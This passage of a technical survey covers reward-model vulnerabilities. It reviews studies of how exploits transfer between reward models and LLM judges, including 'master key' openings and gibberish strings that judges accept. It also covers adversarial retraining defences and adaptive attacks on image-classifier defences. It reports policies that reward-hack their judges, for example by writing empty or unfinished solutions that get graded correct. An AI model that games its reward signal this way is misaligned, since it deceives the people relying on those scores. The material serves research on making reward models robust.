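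### Models that agree on test data and differ elsewhere

Training does not determine the part peculiar to each model, because many different networks fit the same data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which of these models it produces, and the models may behave very differently on other inputs.

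D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which the training data themselves favor reliance on the wrong feature. In one skin-cancer data set, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they suspected, so a classifier could use the ink to improve its accuracy. Every well-trained model should pick up a structural failure, whereas failures due to underspecification should vary from one training run to the next. In the linear example, structural failures contribute to $s$ and those due to underspecification contribute to $u_i$.

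One of their results closely resembles an attack tailored to one model. They analysed a simple network with one layer of fixed random weights and one trained layer. Two such networks with different random weights have indistinguishable error on ordinary test data. A small shift to all the inputs, chosen against one network, tripled that network's error but barely affected the other's, so it exploited almost only weaknesses peculiar to the first network.

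Larger networks showed a milder form of the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on pixelated ones.

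They also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 models correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). But the models' reliance on gender stereotypes about professions, measured by its correlation with American employment figures, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### What happens when only the seed changes

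Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test on reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article.

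The 25 reward models in each group had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 per cent on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). Eisenstein and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of many answers and had the other models score its choice.

| Average score (3 billion parameters) | One random answer | From the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
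|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

When reward models were used to choose Reddit summaries, the model that made the choice scored its picks 0.25 points higher than models with the same pretraining did, and 0.53 points higher than models with different pretraining did. So some of the error specific to one reward model comes from its fine-tuning seed and some from its pretraining seed. Most of the gain also appeared in the other models' scores. Some of the chosen summaries were presumably better, so without an outside judgement we can't tell how much of that shared gain is real improvement and how much is shared error.

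These models also shared an architecture, preference data and a source of pretraining text, which reward models from different developers usually do not. The gaps in the table are therefore probably smaller than those between commercial models. Even so, two models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26 per cent of the time, while two with the same pretraining did so 43 per cent of the time.

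Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble, usually by averaging their scores. The members of a pretraining ensemble differed in their pretraining seeds, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The team used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen answer beat an answer from the starting policy.

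| Win rate (3 billion parameters) | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The error model predicts this order, because averaging removes more error when the members differ more. However, the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but its judgments showed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

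Those policies came from a much more intensive search than best-of-64 sampling. In dialogue, with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the larger model's score for the policy from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 when it used a fine-tuning ensemble. With the more diverse pretraining ensemble, the score still fell, but much less, from 1.75 to 1.22.

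The remaining damage came partly from faults that all the members shared, of which Eisenstein and colleagues identified five. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to roughly 50 per cent, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to contradict. Averaging could not prevent any of these changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, enlarging the ensemble leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased score.

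### Errors inherited from the base model

Certain models share errors that others don't have. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) returned to the ten reward models whose one-word answers they had ranked earlier, and attributed 27 per cent of the variance in the differences between the rankings to the choice of base model. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer used the same preference data on both base models, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

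To isolate the cause, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings, and the difference persisted. It was present in the base models' word probabilities before preference training. This shows that a reward model can keep tendencies that did not come from its preference data, although a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is not itself an exploit. Two Llama-based models could therefore share a fault that a Gemma-based one lacks, so the single shared direction $s$ in the example is a simplification.

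### Two explanations from image classifiers

Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers for years before anyone studied it in reward models. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them but people still recognise them. Other classifiers often mislabel the same images.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, explain this by overlap between the regions in which two classifiers fail. They counted the directions, all at right angles to one another, in which changing an image fools a classifier. If each change must have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the strongest possible effect, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ such directions, so an easily fooled classifier has many. For two simple networks that read handwritten digits, an average of 44 directions fooled the first, and 25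 of those also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the figures were 15 and 2.

They also measured how far an image had to move before each classifier changed its answer. In the direction of the attack, the first digit classifier changed its answer at an average distance of 1.64, and another classifier typically did so only 0.32 before or after that point. The attacks had a size of 5, so they went well past both points. Likewise, in the linear example, an attack 1.4 times as long gains 0.50 on model 2 and succeeds on both models.

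Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ask instead why the regions overlap. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

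$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a change that people can hardly see is enough to reverse the feature. Different classifiers learn the same non-robust features because those features are in the data, so an attack that reverses one of them fools every classifier that relies on it.

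To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a classifier mistook it for another class, and relabelled it as that class. An altered picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. With randomly chosen target classes, it reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. In a related experiment with five network designs, the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from such images.

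Neither explanation implies that attacks always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues added two coloured pixels to images of 3s and 7s, so that the product of the two pixel values revealed the digit. A linear classifier cannot use a product, but a quadratic one relied on it. Without the pixels, over 60 per cent of attacks had transferred between the classifiers. With the pixels added, attacks on one no longer worked on the other, though both remained easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built attacks designed not to transfer and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them.

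### What these explanations predict for reward models

If transfer comes from overlapping regions of failure, more closely related reward models should share more exploits. The evidence so far supports this. Eisenstein and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same pretraining, and attacks on self-grading language models carried over better within the Llama family than from Qwen to Llama. If the overlap explanation is right, exploits that beat the success threshold by a wide margin should also transfer more often. A tester could check this by saving an attacker's outputs at several stages of training and scoring them on other reward models, but no published study appears to have done so.

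If the features explanation is right, shared exploits should exaggerate features that are more common in preferred answers. Two of the shared faults that Eisenstein and colleagues found fit this well. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and the trained policies went much further in both directions. Lists do not fit, since about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Lists might still predict preference among answers that are otherwise alike. If they don't, the bias toward lists came from somewhere else, perhaps pretraining.

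A stricter test would adapt the experiment with mislabelled images to reward models. Researchers would label one reward model's exploits as the preferred answers, train a new reward model on those pairs alone, and measure its accuracy on ordinary pairs. Accuracy above chance would suggest that the exploits contain features that predict preferences. No such experiment appears to have been published.

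Work on images also suggests which models to search for exploits. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks transfer better when they are built on classifiers trained to resist attack than on ordinary ones, and proposes that robust features are more universal. By analogy, a reward model trained to resist attack might be a better source of exploits for a reusable set than an undefended one. This too is untested, but it is at least consistent with the results of Alazraki and colleagues, whose readable preambles raised the grades given by three judges not used in training the preambles.

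### Where the linear picture fails

In the linear example, a change has the same effect on every answer, but this is not true of real reward models. Triple spacing raised one model's score on conspiracy theories and lowered it on workplace emails, and one of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish texts worked only at nearly full length. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen process reward model has weaknesses specific to individual solutions. Their failed token search is weak evidence for this, but a nonlinear model can have such weaknesses, unlike the one in the example.

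The example also assumes that the search finds the best attack. If it did, a tailored attack would always do at least as well as a transferred one, but on Omni-Judge the tailored attack did much worse. A tailored attack may therefore have low success because the search was poor, whereas low success after transfer to a second model may mean that the two models share few errors.

Finally, each model in the example has a single direction of error, so correcting it would leave nothing to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on pairs that penalised the exploits found during an earlier run. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original, and the next policy hacked it again, mostly in different ways.

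## How defences come to fit the known exploits

A developer who has found exploits in a reward model can label them as bad answers and retrain on them, which is called adversarial training. The retrained model usually gives those exploits low scores. It may do so because it no longer makes the mistake behind them, or because it has learned to recognise an incidental feature they share, such as a stock phrase. Rescoring the same exploits can't show which of these happened, but a new search for exploits in the retrained model often can.

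### How the fault survives retraining

In an invented example, a linear reward model overrates false medical claims by 4 points and gives exclamation marks no weight. Every known exploit contains one false claim and three exclamation marks, and the developer pairs each exploit with a sound answer that contains neither. Training on the Bradley-Terry loss changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ in that feature, so the weight on exclamation marks falls three times as fast as the weight on false claims.

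Suppose training stops when the exploits score 1 point below the sound answers, a change of 5 points. By then, the three exclamation marks lower an answer's score by 4.5 points, and the reward for the false claim has fallen by only 0.5. An answer that makes the same claim without exclamation marks still scores 3.5 points more than a sound one.

The result changes if the exploits share the false claim but differ in their incidental features. The table covers the case where each of these features is as strong as the three exclamation marks and appears in an equal share of the exploits.

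| Different incidental features | Lead of a known exploit after training | Lead of the same false claim without any of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| 10 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| 100 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Every exploit lowers the weight on false claims, but only some lower the weight on any one incidental feature. Varied exploits therefore help correct the fault, while a thousand more exploits with exclamation marks would not change the first row.

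Real reward models also rely on incidental features. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that the correct answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions always put the final result in a box, while the wrong ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy on these questions from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

### Training against one attack and testing with others

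Tamber and colleagues retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model in several ways and ran a new beam search against each version. For most of the defences, they make a single edit to each training answer and add a penalty to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}+w\,\Big[\max\big(0,\;R_\theta(x,\tilde y)-R_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the edited version of answer $y$, and the weight $w$ sets the strength of the defence. The penalty is zero unless the edit raised the score. The edit may change the string at random, swap a token using HotFlip or insert an unrelated sentence. Another defence leaves the text alone and alters the numbers that represent its tokens, in whichever direction most increases the loss. Another penalises any difference in score between an answer and its paraphrase.

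The table gives success rates at medium strength, with the average number of search steps in brackets. Failed searches count as 512 steps. An attack that inserts a sentence counts as a success if it raises the score of a good answer by any amount.

| Trained on | Random string edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
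| Random string edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Altered token representations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

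Training on random string edits lowered the success rate of random edits by 26 percentage points and of masked-model swaps by only 3. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the success of that attack, which had rarely worked before, and the three searches still succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Combining every defence except paraphrasing worked best against random edits and HotFlip, but masked-model swaps, which none of the training used, still succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time.

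Training against one attack gave some protection against similar ones. HotFlip training reduced the success of random edits almost as much as training on random edits did, and at the highest strength each defence brought it down to about 30 per cent. The strongest HotFlip training reduced HotFlip's success to 42.0 per cent, but masked-model swaps still worked 89.7 per cent of the time. Random edits and HotFlip tend to garble the text more than masked-model swaps do, so these defences may mostly have trained the reward model to penalise garbled text.

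Because some masked-model swaps improve the answer, no defence could or should bring their success rate to zero.

The success rates understate the benefit of combined training, which also made exploits harder to reach where it did not prevent them. Successful attacks with random edits took about 68 steps on the undefended model and 136 after combined training. For masked-model swaps, the number rose from about 45 to 70.

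### How the search budget changes the result

Because the retrained models need longer searches, a tester who stops early will overestimate their robustness. Tamber and colleagues show this in an appendix using a retriever, a model that scores passages for relevance to a search query. They used random string edits to attack both an undefended retriever and one trained strongly against such edits.

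| Search | Scores per attack, at most | Undefended | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | About 8,200 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | About 131,000 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

With the smaller search budget, retraining seems to prevent 87 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but with sixteen times that budget it prevents only 22 per cent. In both cases the attack is of the type the defence trained on, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the search.

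This comparison was not repeated on a reward model, but the step counts suggest a similar effect. On the reward model trained against random edits, successful random-edit searches took about 130 steps on average, so a limit of 128 would probably have made many of them fail. The training method may help explain this. It penalises a higher score after one edit to a normal answer, but the search makes dozens of edits and soon reaches text unlike anything in training.

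### Adv-RM's two rounds of retraining

Bukharin and colleagues retrain a reward model on exploits that Adv-RM's attacker has found in it. They pair each exploit with an answer from the starting policy that the reward model scores above average, and label the exploit as the worse of the two. They don't check the labels individually, because the attack succeeds often enough that most should be right. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and retrain the model from scratch. A new attacker then searches the retrained model for further exploits, and after two rounds of this process the attack no longer worked.

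This is a much better test than rescoring old exploits, since each attacker trains against the current reward model. But every attacker uses the same method, so an attacker's failure shows only that retraining has removed the exploits this kind of search easily finds. It provides little evidence about mistakes that both reward models share, which the attacker avoids by design, or about the kind of gibberish TOMPA used to fool a reward model that led a benchmark. Tamber and colleagues point out that the retrained models were not tested against standard attacks in the Adv-RM study.

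There is some evidence that shared mistakes survived, since Beigi and colleagues found that policies trained after Adv-RM retraining were still often sycophantic.

In simulation, about 1,000 exploits gave the best policies, and adding more made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their exploits are not very diverse, so a large number causes overfitting. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the diversity while keeping the number fixed. Mislabelled exploits could also contribute. So could the preferred answer in each pair, because every added pair trains the reward model to favour another ordinary answer from the starting policy.

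### The judge trained against master keys

Zhao and colleagues built a defence against the empty openings, or "master keys", that had fooled many judges. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of its questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as incorrect. These sentences typically describe what the problem requires without solving any of it. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples to produce a judge called Master-RM.

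The added data contained none of the ten master keys, but Master-RM accepted them only 0.1 per cent of the time on average. Its agreement with human graders remained high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the defence generalises to unseen attacks.

Two comparisons weaken this conclusion. The original Qwen model accepted the keys 12.6 per cent of the time, and Multi-sub RM, trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, accepted them 1.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning to grade rather than from the added openings. The test keys also resemble the training data, since several are openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." Zhao and colleagues leave cues at the end of an answer, such as signs of self-checking, to future work.

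Li and colleagues later tried their pool of transferred strings on both judges. The table shows the share of problems on which at least one string from the pool got a "Yes" when submitted in place of an answer.

| Test | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten master keys, average over five question sets | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| New strings, AIME | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| New strings, MATH | 10.8% | 9.6% |
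| New strings, GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| New strings, mixed subjects | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The top row is an average for single keys, so it can't be compared with the other rows, but the comparison between the two judges is fair within each row. The 20,000 added examples cut the success of the master keys by about 90% and hardly affected the new strings. Both judges were already fairly robust, and neither accepted a wrong solution when Li and colleagues appended the strings to it. But these attacks were transferred from other models, and Li and colleagues did not run their search on Master-RM, so they could easily have missed exploits specific to it.

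Their own defence is a clearer example of fitting to known exploits. They retrained Omni-Judge on 265 strings found on Llama models, then tested it on 572 different strings found on other model families. They sorted the training strings by form into nine types, such as imitations of chat markers or short ordinary text, and compared several ways of choosing among them.

| Strings used in retraining | Success of the Llama strings | Success of strings from other families |
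|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| All 265, sampled without balancing | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each type | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 10 that each worked on the most problems | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| 50, of which 41 came from two types | 0.7% | 99.9% |

All five retrained judges look almost perfect on the Llama strings. Their results on the other strings range from 4.0 to 99.9 per cent, and two judges do far worse than the undefended judge. After unbalanced retraining, almost all the attacks that still succeeded on the mixed-subject questions used strings that imitated the heading above the reference answer. Searches on Qwen models had found such strings, but the Llama pool contained none.

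Li and colleagues do not fully explain why some of the defences backfired. Half of their training examples were correct answers in untidy formats, labelled "Yes", so the judge may have learned to accept any untidy text that lacked the bad strings it had seen in training. They trained each version only once, so another run might give quite different numbers. The ordering of the versions still supports their conclusion that the range of types matters more than the number of strings.

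Retraining does not always fit a defence to the known exploits. On Qwen3-30B, even unbalanced retraining reduced the success rate of strings from other families from 98.3 to 0.4 per cent. No single type of string dominated the Qwen training pool, whereas 44 per cent of the strings in the Llama pool imitated chat markers.

Li and colleagues also repeated their search on the retrained judges and found nothing that worked on either Omni-Judge or Qwen3-30B. They then tried 3,954 new strings from searches on two other models. For 12.3 per cent of problems, at least one of these strings succeeded against the version of Omni-Judge with balanced training, so the repeated search had missed some of that judge's weaknesses.

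### Defences built on fixed transformations

Other defences avoid collecting exploits and instead change the training data according to a general rule. Wu and colleagues train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating of answer $y$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase written by a language model, they minimise the average of

$$\big(R_\theta(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(R_\theta(x,y)-R_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

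with $\alpha=10$. They test the result on reWordBench, which applies 28 fixed transformations to RewardBench questions. These include typing errors, extra quotation marks, renamed variables in computer code and instructions to ignore a passage. The transformations should leave the ranking of the two answers unchanged.

| Questions | Standard model, original | Standard model, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
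|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases alone improved accuracy on transformed questions in three of the four groups. Most of the transformations don't resemble paraphrasing, so the training did generalise, but accuracy on the original questions fell by 2 to 6 points. On safety questions, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard model on both the original and the transformed versions. Its accuracy fell less under transformation only because it started lower.

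The transformations are the same for every model, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks learned for a particular model to do more damage. The results of Tamber and colleagues support this, since paraphrase training lowered the success of their three searches by at most 1.3 points. But their version of the training may have been weaker, because they aimed for strengths that kept the ordinary loss below that of the undefended model, while Wu and colleagues accepted lower accuracy on the original questions.

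A fixed test suite can also influence defences that are never trained on it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare a newer defence, CROME, with earlier ones. If researchers keep adopting whichever method does best on reWordBench's 28 transformations, they will gradually come to favour methods that suit those transformations.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, propose a rule aimed at any feature whose appeal does not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a cheerful opening. They add answers written for other prompts to the training data. They label an answer to the actual prompt as better than an answer to another prompt, and they label two answers to other prompts as a tie. Long or well-formatted answers to other prompts now appear as losers, so these features become much less useful for predicting the winner, and the developer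 doesn't need to know which features are the problem.

The RRM paper tested its training rule by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. Reward models then chose the best of 8 or 64 new answers, some of which began with the same phrase. The model trained with the RRM rule chose answers with the phrase less often than the standard model did. On RewardBench, the rule raised average accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, with a gain of 14 points on difficult chat and a loss of 4 on reasoning.

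The rule helps much less with faults that depend on the prompt. An answer that agrees with a user's mistake is a response to that user's message, so mixing answers between prompts does little to teach the model to penalise it. Mixing also does not obviously teach the model to penalise an answer that merely repeats the prompt, a weakness that Adv-RM found in a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. Liu and colleagues did not run an adversarial search against their reward model, so how well it would resist one is unknown.

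### Why partial robustness can still help

Developers mainly want a reward model that keeps working throughout policy training, and several of these defences helped. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues with real preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM's retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional ones. In simulation, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse as training continued. RRM was a strong competitor, even though none of its mismatched answers fooled the reward model when Bukharin and colleagues used them as attacks in the simulation. Training data can evidently reduce reward hacking without containing successful exploits.

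Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an undefended reward model and with versions that had received combined training. Policies trained with the defended versions drifted less from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence per token. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the policy from the medium-strength version better in 46.1 per cent of comparisons and the policy from the undefended model better in 39.9 per cent, with the rest tied. With a KL penalty half as large, the figures were 46.3 and 42.6 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

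Less drift alone does not prove less reward hacking, because a policy might also drift less if it learned less. The judge's preference suggests that this is not the explanation here. Better accuracy could explain part of the gain, since the medium-strength reward model scored 67.8 per cent on preference benchmarks and the undefended one scored 66.9. But the high-strength model scored only 67.1, and its policies did about as well as the medium-strength model's, so some of the benefit probably came from robustness.

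These gains were possible even though a search could still fool a similarly trained reward model up to 97 per cent of the time. The search could make 131,000 attempts on one answer, with no penalty for strange text, whereas the policies wrote four answers per prompt in a single pass through the training prompts, with a KL penalty. A policy can also raise its score by writing better answers, so a defence can help just by making exploits harder to reach than real improvements.

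The formula for the ideal policy shows why a partial defence may be enough for one training run but not for another that optimises harder. Suppose an exploit scores 10 points more than a good answer and requires 15 unusual tokens, each a hundred times less likely than a normal one. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the exploit's odds by $\exp(100)$, while the unusual tokens reduce them by a factor of $100^{15}$, or about $\exp(69)$, so the exploit becomes far more likely than the good answer. If retraining doubles the number of unusual tokens required, the reduction becomes about $\exp(138)$ and the policy will practically never write the exploit, though a search without a penalty could still find it. Optimising harder by halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the multiplier to $\exp(200)$, making the exploit more likely than the good answer again.

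Li and colleagues tested this directly with judge models. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. With the original judge, five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K collapsed. None did with the retrained judge. Most of the wrong answers accepted by the original judge were empty, and retraining cut the number of accepted empty answers across all runs from 11,594 to 74. The policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge.

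They also used General-Verifier, the judge that had best resisted the transferred strings. All five training runs collapsed. The policies wrote unfinished solutions with no answer, and General-Verifier generated an answer while grading them and marked it as correct.

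## What adversarial machine learning learned about adaptive attacks

General-Verifier resisted strings transferred from other models but not the policies trained against it. Researchers who defend image classifiers encountered the same problem years before anyone attacked a reward model. Their defences usually stopped existing adversarial examples (slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels) but failed when someone designed an attack for that defence.

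### Ten detectors

Early defences could not make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several research groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An uninformed attacker did not know about the detector and attacked only the classifier. A fully informed attacker had the detector's weights and looked for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. A partly informed attacker knew how the developers had trained the detector but could not inspect it. This attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data, attacked the substitute and relied on the resulting images to transfer to the real detector.

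One of the detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits, retrained with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It detected images from two older attacks almost perfectly, and it caught 98.5 per cent of images from a stronger attack when the attacker did not know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same stronger attack on the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10 per cent more alteration than was needed to fool the original classifier. The network had learned to recognise one set of adversarial examples, but there were others almost as close to the original images.

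Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Each attack minimises a loss function, a number that should be low only when an image fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

The retrained digit classifier also did badly on small colour photographs, where it had to reject 40 per cent of ordinary images to catch 70 per cent of attacks. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists Carlini and Wagner's advice to later researchers, which includes testing on several datasets and reporting false alarms along with detections. For reward models, the equivalent is to report accuracy on ordinary pairs next to the attack success rate. A model that gives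 low scores to anything unusual will resist many exploits but also penalise good answers.

### Hidden gradients

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified a common reason why defences looked stronger than they were. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the output changes with a small change in each pixel. Some defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

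Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change in brightness then almost never affects the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But small changes can still fool the classifier, because raising a pixel from 124 to 126 changes the rounded value from 120 to 130. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding, then checking each image on the model with rounding included.

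Attacking an undefended copy of the classifier and transferring the images also avoids the problem, and it lets the tester check the tailored attack. An attacker with full access to a model can always submit an image found elsewhere, so the best attack with full access must do at least as well as any transferred one. If a transferred attack does better, the tailored search is faulty and its low success rate is not evidence of robustness. This limits an inference Carlini and Wagner made in 2017, that a less informed attack will fail if a fully informed one does. The inference holds for the best possible attack, but not for an algorithm without a usable gradient.

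Most searches that researchers run on reward models use only the scores, so hidden gradients can't stop them. Tiwari and colleagues' token search used gradients and failed on the Qwen process reward model. That model counts only the lowest step score, so the gradient is zero for all the other steps. Reinforcement learning, which needs only scores, easily exploited the same model. This pattern would strongly suggest a hidden gradient in an image classifier, but the evidence is weaker here because the policy could write a whole new answer, while the token search could only add text.

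Score-only searches can have a similar problem with judge models. If a judge outputs only "YES" or "NO", most edits leave the verdict unchanged, and the search gets no information about which of them brought the answer closer to acceptance. Li and colleagues' search on Omni-Judge failed for a different reason, but the transfer check would have detected that failure too.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

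In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-examined thirteen newer defences and broke all of them. The developers of each defence had already tried an adaptive attack, but those attacks were too weak. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes how an expert builds a stronger one. The expert starts from a standard attack, adjusts its settings, removes or replaces parts of the network that block the gradient, and chooses a new loss function. Tramèr's team used nine different loss functions for the thirteen defences. Building such an attack takes a lot of work, which the expert must repeat for each defence.

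In the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without manual tuning. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the label, and one uses only the model's outputs, so a hidden gradient does not affect it. AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of many published defences, by up to 10 per cent, and became a standard minimum test. A defence that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack better suited to it.

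AutoAttack uses the same procedure on every model but computes new images for each one, so it is not the image equivalent of a fixed exploit set. The reward model test most like it is the beam search of Tamber and colleagues, which also runs afresh on every model. The history of image defences therefore shows that even a new search on each model can overestimate robustness if the procedure does not suit the defence.

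Yao and colleagues automated part of the expert's work. Their tool has access to the running model but not to its training data, and it designs an attack in four steps:

1. It tries replacing parts of the network with smoother approximations, or removing them, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. Images found on this version count only if they also fool the original.
2. It tests 64 combinations of attack algorithm, settings and loss function on 100 images, using the results so far to choose each new combination.
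3. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and tests again, until one attack remains.
4. It sets aside the images that this attack fools and searches for another attack on the rest, up to a total of three.

The table shows the share of images that five of the 24 defences handled correctly under attack. The permitted changes to the images differ between some rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

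| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated design | Automated design, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5.2% | 5.2% | – |
| Classifier A with added layers that hide gradients | 15.3% | 5.2% | – |
| Classifier with a detector | 77.6% | 39.5% | 26.9% (eight attacks) |
| Adversarial training plus a component that hides gradients | 64.9% | 63.6% | 17.7% (30 seconds per image) |
| Strong adversarially trained classifier | 62.8% | 62.8% | – |

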